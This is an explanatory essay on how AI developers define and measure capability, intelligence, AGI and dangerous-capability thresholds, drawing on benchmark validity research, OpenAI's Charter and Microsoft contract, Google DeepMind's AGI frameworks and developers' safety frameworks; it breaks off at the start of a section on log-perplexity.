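# What AI developers disclose about how they define and measure capability and intelligence

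## What a claim about AI capability consists of

Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build large AI models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text, images and code and can then answer questions, write software or work through longer tasks on a computer. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model report (a document about the model and its tests, often titled "model card" or "system card") and a shorter announcement for the general public. In these texts, the company may describe the model as more capable than its predecessor, as good as a human expert at some kind of work, or as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above roughly human level. Such a description is usually based on a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Getting from the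 score to the description takes several steps, and the developer may or may not publish each one.

### Performance, capability and intelligence

Performance is what a model did on one occasion, for example 410 right answers out of 500. Capability is what the model can do under stated conditions. Evaluators cannot observe capability directly, so they infer it from performance, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates both errors with a student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, and a student who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. Similarly, a model can pass because its training data contained the test questions (train-test overlap, or contamination). It can also fail because it cannot produce the answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible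 answers may show that it has the ability, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers who study language models worry a great deal about overestimating capability but, according to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, hardly ever about underestimating it.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. "Reliably" rules out lucky guesses. "If it tried" is an odd phrase to apply to a program, but it helps explain why evaluators put so much work into elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools, number of attempts and amount of computing that bring out a model's best performance.

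Intelligence is an even broader construct (the property a test is meant to measure, as opposed to the score). According to *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. No single test comes close to covering that ability.

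### Five things a developer can disclose

Suppose a developer announces, "Our model reasons at expert level." It can disclose what it means by those words, which test it used, how it ran the test, what result it got, how uncertain that result is, and why the result supports the claim.

The words in a capability claim can have several meanings. "Reasoning" could mean deducing a conclusion from premises, solving a long maths problem or weighing conflicting evidence, and a model may be good at one of these and poor at another. An "expert" could be a doctoral student or the best person in the field. Without definitions, a reader cannot tell what result would show the claim to be false. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of measurement: the loose background concept, a systematized version of it,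 the measuring instrument and the measurements themselves. It observes that machine-learning researchers seem to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. In the invented example, the developer would go from "reasoning" to a set of questions without first specifying what "reasoning" means.

A developer might say that its test consists of 500 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. If the questions are public, readers can check whether they require reasoning or mostly remembered facts, which is impossible if the developer mentions only "a challenging internal evaluation". Small features of a test can greatly affect what its results show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good AIME result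 would therefore not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

A capability claim also includes the conditions of testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that identify the system under test (its name, version and any extra training) and the conditions it runs under (settings, auxiliary tools, the amount of text or number of queries allowed, and hardware). The model may have answered each question once, unaided, or it may have had web search, a calculator and a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Without knowing which, a reader cannot tell whether the product on sale would do as well.

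A claim of "expert level" also depends on the experts, whose test conditions matter as much as the AI's. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two people then attempted each task with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the AI systems had. The best human attempt became the expert baseline, which set a higher bar than an average would have. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, also calls for identical instructions and tools for people and machines, but it would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The same model could easily meet one of these baselines and miss the other, which is why *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI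 Leveling Human Scales* (2026) says that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and what qualified them as experts.

Suppose the model answered 410 of the 500 questions correctly, or 82%, and the experts averaged 79%. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the usual 95% margin of error on the model's score is about 3.4 percentage points, so its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 78.6% to 85.4%. The experts' average falls within that range and has its own margin of error. A reader who sees only "82% against 79%" cannot tell that the model's lead may be noise. Reports often leave out this uncertainty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks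 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

What remains is the reasoning from result to conclusion, the part that is easiest to leave out because the score seems to speak for itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow a method from educational testing and write the argument as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measurements on a set of models, A for additional assumptions and I for the inference being drawn. That inference can be broken into smaller ones, and if any of them fails, the conclusion is unsupported, however good the evidence for the others. For the invented claim, the developer must first argue that the model would also score about 82% on fresh questions of the same kind. This requires that the test questions played no part in building the model, that they are a fair sample and that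 there are enough of them. The developer must then argue that the result carries over to other tests of scientific reasoning, and that such tests measure reasoning. A customer who wants to act on the claim also needs an argument that a model that reasons well is suited to the job in question.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the construct it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to judge tests of traits, such as personality, that nobody can check directly. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the construct. For example, 500 science questions contain no legal argument or planning. A test can also measure abilities outside the construct, such as memory for facts or skill at eliminating silly options. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the effect of these irrelevant abilities is hard to detect,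 since it may push a score up or down.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmark papers from leading conferences, most of them recent. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions covered contested notions such as "harmlessness". Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

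The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, examined the benchmark questions themselves. They drew up scales for 18 abilities, rated how much of each ability individual questions demand, and compared the results for 14 benchmarks with what the designers had claimed to measure. The best match was 40%, for a science benchmark called SciBench. Nine of the 14, including one named "Reasoning", had no overlap. The percentages depend on the team's list of abilities, though a list would have to be very different to produce overlap for all nine.

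*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless" and misleading. That goes further than the reviews do. A benchmark with a vague construct can still show that one model answers its questions better than another. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't justify calling the measured skill "reasoning".

### Why a score needs a theory of capability

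Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, press the point further. In their view a score is evidence of capability only if the evaluator already has a theory of what being capable means, and most evaluators have one without noticing. Anyone who reports the percentage of right answers is relying on classical test theory, which says that an observed score φ equals a true score θ plus random error ε:

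φ = θ + ε

A simple percentage score counts every question equally. Item response theory, which is used in many adaptive school tests, assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. A right answer to a hard question therefore raises the estimate of ability more than a right answer to an easy one. Other theories treat capability as a list of skills, each of which the test-taker has or lacks, instead of a single ability.

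The researchers applied several of these theories to the same data from seven small open models, which answered many rewordings of each question across eight tasks. Percentage scores and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order, but the interpretations differed. One model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm-detection task, yet item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because those questions were easier. A simple skills model attributed poor results in recommending films to weak social reasoning. When the researchers added "world knowledge" as a separate skill, the skills model attributed much of the weakness to that instead, and its estimates of social reasoning rose markedly even though the answers were the same.

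Evaluators can fairly reasonably treat a human test-taker's mistakes as random noise around a true ability, but a language model's results shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the settings and the preceding text. A benchmark normally has one phrasing per question, so an evaluator who uses it cannot separate the model's ability from the effect of the phrasing.

One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools. Developers need a quick, standard number to see whether a change helped, and a theory of capability would slow them down. Another is that a benchmark should predict what happens in use, whatever it measures. Jo and Wilson accept both purposes but reply that hidden assumptions cause harm when people reuse a score outside its original context. That seems right, particularly for public claims. An engineer can compare two versions of a model without a theory of reasoning,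 but a company that says publicly that its model reasons at expert level is making more than an engineering claim. Choosing a theory is difficult, though. Jo and Wilson do not say which is correct (they think none is best for every purpose), and psychologists have argued over theories of human cognition for decades. For now, a developer can state its assumptions and check whether its conclusion holds under different ones.

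### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues propose that developers stop claiming intelligence for their models and that evaluators instead ask how generally and how reliably a model performs. They find three assumptions in talk of intelligent models: that a good system handles many kinds of task (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success (realism). They argue that only generality is needed. As evidence, they show that models that do better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as an intelligence test, do not consistently do better on practical tasks such as coding or on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

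The proposed alternative starts from a curve that plots a model's success against task difficulty. Two models can have the same average while one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on scattered tasks, including trivial ones. A buyer would much rather have the first model, because its failures are predictable. The alternative measures generality as the inverse of the curve's spread, so a model scores higher if it succeeds consistently up to some difficulty and fails beyond it.

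Under their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond gets a generality score nearly three times that of a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2, although the second model can do everything the first can and more. Generality therefore needs to be reported with a separate measure of capability level. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks and decide how difficult each one is, which brings back most of the problems of construct validity.

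Realism also has more support than Dhar and colleagues suggest. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a similar pattern in people led psychologists to propose general intelligence. Studies of models have variously found one, two, or three underlying factors, a disagreement the ADeLe Team attribute to changing sets of models and too narrow a choice of tests. Dhar and colleagues' practical advice on disclosure holds up whether or not realism is right, because others can check the claim that a model "succeeds on nine in ten tasks of these kinds, up to this difficulty" but not the claim that it is "more intelligent".

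### Why scores give order but not distance

Even a valid test does not by itself justify phrases like "a big leap" or "twice as capable", because the gap between two models' scores depends on the test's mix of easy and hard problems. Suppose the weakest of three models solves only easy problems, the middle one solves easy and medium problems, and the strongest solves all of them. A test with 60 easy, 20 medium and 20 hard problems gives them 60, 80 and 100 points. A test with 20 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard problems gives them 20, 80 and 100. The order is the same on both tests, but the gap between the weakest model and the middle one is 20 points on the first and 60 on the second, and nothing about the models determines which gap is right.

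An ordinal scale gives only order, while on an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no available measure of AI capability is an interval scale, including the more elaborate indexes that combine many benchmarks. He compares these measures to a school test, where someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. A claim about order can hold when test scores are only loosely linked to ability, but a claim about the size of a difference needs a link that is close to a law of nature.

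Image recognition offers some evidence for the distinction. Researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, long the field's main benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking.

Rankings can also be unreliable, mostly when models are close together. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports that when random halves of its 899-question knowledge test were drawn repeatedly, the top ten models kept nearly the same order, but gaps below about 2 percentage points were too small to resolve. Sometimes there is no single order, because which model is better depends on what it is used for. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* cites two Google models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20%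 of the hardest tier, while the other solved about 60% and 5%.

### Who reads the disclosures

Researchers want to repeat a test or build on it, so they need the questions, the settings and the scoring in full. A company considering buying access to a model only needs to know whether the model will do the company's work at the price and with the tools on offer. A high score is of little use to the company if the model was tested under conditions that no customer gets.

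For regulators deciding whether a model is safe enough to release or needs extra safeguards, underestimating its abilities is a greater worry than overestimating them. If a developer tests for a dangerous ability with weak prompts and too few attempts, a low score is not good evidence that the model lacks that ability. Regulators therefore need to know how hard the developer tried to draw it out.

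The public and many policymakers mostly see the written claim rather than the score behind it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that benchmark results on their own are unclear to people outside the field, and that even AI researchers cannot easily say what they imply for real tasks. It has therefore developed nine scales for abilities such as language and social interaction, each with five levels described in plain words. Where tests are missing, experts judge the level. This approach makes the scales readable but sacrifices some rigour. The ratings also go out of date quickly, and those in the first version date from November 2024.

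None of these readers can make a decision based on the score alone, even if it is valid. A law firm that accepts everything claimed about the invented model, including its 82% score, still has to work out how failures on the other 18% would affect it.

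## How developers define general intelligence and dangerous capability

Developers define two kinds of ability in advance: general intelligence, which several of them are trying to build, and dangerous capability, which should trigger extra safeguards. Such a definition is useful to outsiders only if they could use it to judge whether a model meets it. They would need to know which tasks count, which people to compare the model with, how many tasks it has to pass, and who decides doubtful cases.

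### OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), credits this definition with focusing on what a system can do rather than how it works, and with suggesting a yardstick, economic value. But artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which many people would count as part of intelligence, may have no clear market value. A system might also have to go on sale before anyone could measure the value of its work, even if it could already do that work.

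The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose AI systems outperformed people in jobs that employ 40% of workers and pay 60% of all wages. They would qualify as AGI if "most work" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of workers. The Charter does not specify which measure to use, whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, or whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues guess that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

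The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with the right values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise depends on the definition of AGI, and under this one nobody could be sure of recognising AGI when it was built. An outsider who wanted to hold OpenAI to the promise would have to forecast AGI's arrival despite that uncertainty.

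OpenAI's later statements did not make the definition any sharper. In July 2024 the company introduced a five-level scale for its own progress, running from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on it. That same year the chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. He expected that people would disagree about the month or even the year of its arrival, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

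### The Microsoft contract

A vague definition is a bigger problem when money depends on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) begins in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration that its own board controlled.

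The two companies did not disclose their 2023 agreement, but the news site The Information reported on it in December 2024, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the idea of outperforming people at most valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

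The reported condition was the *ability* to generate the profits, which someone would have to estimate from future prices, costs and competition. An accountant could confirm only profits that OpenAI had already earned. Profit is also weak evidence of general intelligence. A popular product that does one thing well could earn $100 billion, while a very general system might earn little if rivals sold something similar for less.

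In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies would also continue to share revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so Microsoft would lose less from a declaration than under the previous terms.

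The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone. Little changed for the public, however, because the announcement did not identify the panel's members, the definition they would apply or the evidence they would ask for. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but again did not give the definition.

Two months later, the question lost most of its financial importance. Under the April 2026 terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Willison reasonably concludes that the AGI clause is dead. On that reading, OpenAI no longer has an obvious contractual reason to ask a panel to confirm that it has built AGI.

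At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was reasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI, he replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

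There was plenty of evidence that Astra was highly capable, including a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but it was hard to decide what that evidence showed. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had then formalised and checked it. AGI Society therefore warns against crediting one system with what several systems have done. A company could have a model for every task on a list but no single model that could do them all.

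### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues proposed replacing a single threshold for general intelligence with a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A system is narrow if it is built for one task or a clearly limited set, and general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

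| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 (2023) |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
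| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The examples in the table mostly reflect the state of AI in September 2023. From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall.

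The grid shows how differently people use the term "AGI". In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues place that usage at level 1 and the Charter's definition at level 4. They place an older definition by Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, at level 2. Two people could therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, and naming the level each of them means would show them why.

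Applying the grid to a new model is harder, because Morris and colleagues do not specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. Suppose an evaluator picks 100 cognitive tasks and a model reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 85 of them. The model is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging AGI if it means at least 90%. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, and leave the exact figure to future research.

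Morris and colleagues also suggest that an evaluator can easily show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. However, if a system can fail some tasks and still qualify, a single failure doesn't rule it out, and the evaluator again needs to know how many failures would. The evaluator must also decide whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. Morris and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task. A median accountant performs better with modern software than with a pencil, so allowing software could lower a model's level even if the model's own performance stayed the same.

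Another weakness is that generality has only two values. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, proposes five levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these depend on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. This scale would distinguish a chess program from a system that handles half of all office work. It would still require an agreed list of tasks, because counting the tasks a system has mastered requires deciding what counts as one task.

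Morris and colleagues recommend that model cards describe a model's mixture of levels, so that readers can see where it is Expert and where it is only Emerging. This may be the most useful part of the paper for disclosure, and it doesn't require deciding whether a model is AGI. A developer could do this for the tasks it has tested, as long as it also said which people it compared the model with.

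### The cognitive framework of 2026

In March 2026 Google DeepMind returned to the problem with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which replaces an open-ended range of tasks with ten mental faculties taken from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

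An evaluator would test the system on tasks that target each faculty. The developer should keep the tasks private so that the answers cannot end up in training data, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with an upper secondary education would then do the same tasks. For each faculty, the evaluator would calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms. The ten percentages would make up the system's cognitive profile.

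This baseline and the one in *Levels of AGI* both use percentiles, but of different groups of people. For example, the median adult who can translate Portuguese into English is fluent in both languages, while the median adult with a secondary education in most countries knows hardly any Portuguese. A weak translation program could easily be above the 50th percentile on this baseline and near the bottom on the one in *Levels of AGI*, which includes only adults who have the skill.

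A worked example shows why the framework uses a profile instead of an average. Suppose system A is at the 95th percentile on nine faculties and the 20th on learning. Its average is:

(9 × 95 + 20) / 10 = 87.5

System B is at the 55th percentile on all ten faculties, so it averages 55 and is above the human median on each. An index based on averages would rank A far higher. But under the framework, A has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. For example, it might draft excellent contracts but never learn the procedures of the office using it. Google DeepMind's researchers hold that a system that falls behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so A would fail that test despite its high average.

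By the same reasoning, the standard is higher than "human-level" suggests. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them (½ to the tenth power). People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. System B would be slightly above average at everything, so it would be more of an all-rounder than most people.

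The profile can still hide weaknesses within a faculty. Learning, for instance, covers six abilities, including learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice. The simplest scoring method combines the results of all the tasks, so strength in five abilities could offset a severe weakness in the sixth. The framework also allows more sophisticated methods, such as item response theory, and does not specify which to use. It does not define a profile that would count as AGI. Under the framework, even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

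Many of the necessary tests did not exist when the framework came out. In the launch announcement for *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them. Researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. For now, an outsider could complete only part of a system's profile and could not be sure what a low percentile would mean for its users.

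### Testing the model or the whole system

Google DeepMind's researchers recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that developers often do not disclose their products' components, that these may be impossible to separate, and that results for the model alone would not represent what people use. These are good reasons, but the choice makes intelligence depend partly on the software around the model. The researchers compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than how much it can recall. Giving people the same tools, as the framework requires, would make the comparison fairer, but testers would still have to decide which tools to allow.

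GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied widely with the software used to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system has to work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs tests of general intelligence, evaluated Astra on it. AGI Society reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The higher figure may be the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but a customer whose software discards the reasoning may get performance closer to the lower figure.

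### "Powerful AI" and "superintelligence"

Anthropic mostly uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described such a system in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could use everything available to a person working on a computer, and could complete tasks that take people hours, days or weeks. It could also run as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

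Outsiders could check some of Amodei's description. Evaluators can time people on a task, see whether a model completes it, and measure the model's speed. The comparison with Nobel Prize winners is much less clear, because a prize usually rewards one discovery in one field, often made decades earlier, and there is no test on which prize winners have set a standard score. Amodei describes what he expects but doesn't specify what result a model would need to achieve to meet the description.

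Meta and xAI have offered less detail. On a call with investors in July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. A single mental task that people do better would refute a claim to have built this, but nobody could confirm the claim, because there is no complete list of the ways in which people are intelligent. His open letter on "personal superintelligence", published the same day, describes what the technology might do for its users but does not define it. xAI has given its mission as understanding the universe, which does not specify a level of ability, and its founder, Elon Musk, has used AGI to mean AI smarter than the smartest human. None of these statements includes a list of tasks or a way to test the result.

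### Whether general intelligence can be defined

Some critics think the concept of general intelligence is itself flawed. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are still changing so much, but this also makes them poor long-term planners. She expects similar limits to apply to machines.

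Gopnik's argument is strong against a single scale of intelligence but weaker against a profile, which could show high learning and low planning side by side. A profile is still open to the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan's objection to intelligence tests in general. He sees the tests as snapshots of what a culture values and teaches. Many teenagers now learn calculus, which was beyond almost everyone a few hundred years ago, yet people have not necessarily become more intelligent. If schooling changes, a model's percentile among people will change too. Measures with no human baseline, such as log-perplexity (how well a model predicts unseen text), avoid this problem but cannot show that a model is at human level.

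The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that tests designed for people mean the same thing when a machine takes them. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that lawyers do, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. Held-out tasks address part of her concern by guarding against memorised answers. Whether a machine's score predicts the same range of abilities as a person's would need separate testing.

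Evidence about what models can do may not settle whether they are AGI, because the answer depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definition considered, the claim passed only under those based on task performance. It failed under the Levels of AGI, under a definition built on psychologists' tests of human abilities, and under one that treats intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so other researchers might reach different verdicts in some cases, but it is harder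 to dispute that the answer depends on the definition.

Astra's arrival similarly divided people who have worked on general intelligence for years. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the first large language models, because learning to predict text gave them an open-ended range of abilities. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. They disagree mainly about which abilities matter, so another benchmark score would not resolve their disagreement.

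*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the field should give up AGI as its goal. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author of *Levels of AGI*, takes the opposite view and defends the levels as "a very practical, empirical definition". Her paper argues that shared definitions let people compare models, assess risks and give policymakers clear criteria. Without a shared definition, legislators who use "AGI" in a statute have to choose among rival meanings. Pei Wang, another computer scientist, thinks no regulation could fit them all.

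Morris is right that a rough shared definition is better than none for some purposes. Others can examine a claim like "Level 2 on most of these 100 tasks, compared with skilled adults", unlike "we are in the AGI era". But the levels allow such claims only once someone has supplied the tasks and the pass mark. Until then, people can use the levels to describe their disagreements but not to resolve them, so the levels alone can't support a law or a contract.

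### Capability thresholds

Safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle severe risks, mostly do not define intelligence. The developer starts from a harm, works out what ability would let a model make that harm much more likely (the capability threshold), and commits to extra safeguards for any model with that ability. Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, used levels modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, as Morris and colleagues note.

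OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open up new ones. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, using tools but no human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

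This is far easier to test than a definition of AGI, because an attack on a computer system either works or fails. But if a model breaks into 6 of 20 test systems, OpenAI must still decide whether 6 is "many", whether the 20 were as well defended as a real power grid or bank, and whether the model failed on the other 14 because it lacked the ability or because the testers made too little effort to elicit it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. An outside evaluator could repeat the attacks only if OpenAI provided a version of the model that would not refuse to carry them out.

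Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known kinds of these weapons and use them. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons and focuses on help for teams that already have expertise and resources.

"Significantly help" implies a comparison with what the same people could do using textbooks and a search engine. The natural test is to compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. Researchers can't let volunteers make a real weapon, so they use harmless laboratory work or written plans as a substitute. Suppose 10% of volunteers complete the substitute task without the model and 15% with it. The gain is 5 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms, but the threshold doesn't specify how large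 a gain is significant, so an outsider can't tell whether this one is. Anthropic has to judge both that and how closely the substitute resembles making a real weapon.

Assessing whether a model could design a novel weapon requires even more judgement, because there is no known example to compare its answer with. Experts can judge whether a design seems plausible, but confirming that it would work could require making it. A developer can test related skills, such as planning experiments or designing harmless molecules, but then has to argue that the results indicate whether the model could design a weapon.

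A company also decides what to do when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant weapons threshold, although it had not concluded that the model had done so. This was cautious, but it means that the safeguards are not proof of the ability. Readers need to know whether the developer found the ability or could not rule it out.

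Developers also have opposite incentives when they apply definitions of AGI and of dangerous capability. Announcing AGI may attract customers and investors, while reporting a dangerous capability brings extra costs and may delay a release. Aguilera Briones argues that profiting from a particular verdict does not make an author's definition false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard. A company may claim too much about AGI, but it is more likely to claim too little about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. It can do so without saying anything false when the threshold uses words such as "many" and "significantly".

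## How developers measure overall progress

Developers also track how fast their models are improving overall, using summary measures that give each new model a single number. A definition of AGI or a capability threshold is little help with this, because a model either meets it or doesn't, and most improvement happens between thresholds. Companies rarely publish these summary measures, but in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each released some figures.

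### How log-perplexity works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents and code. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers then train the resulting base model further, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks.

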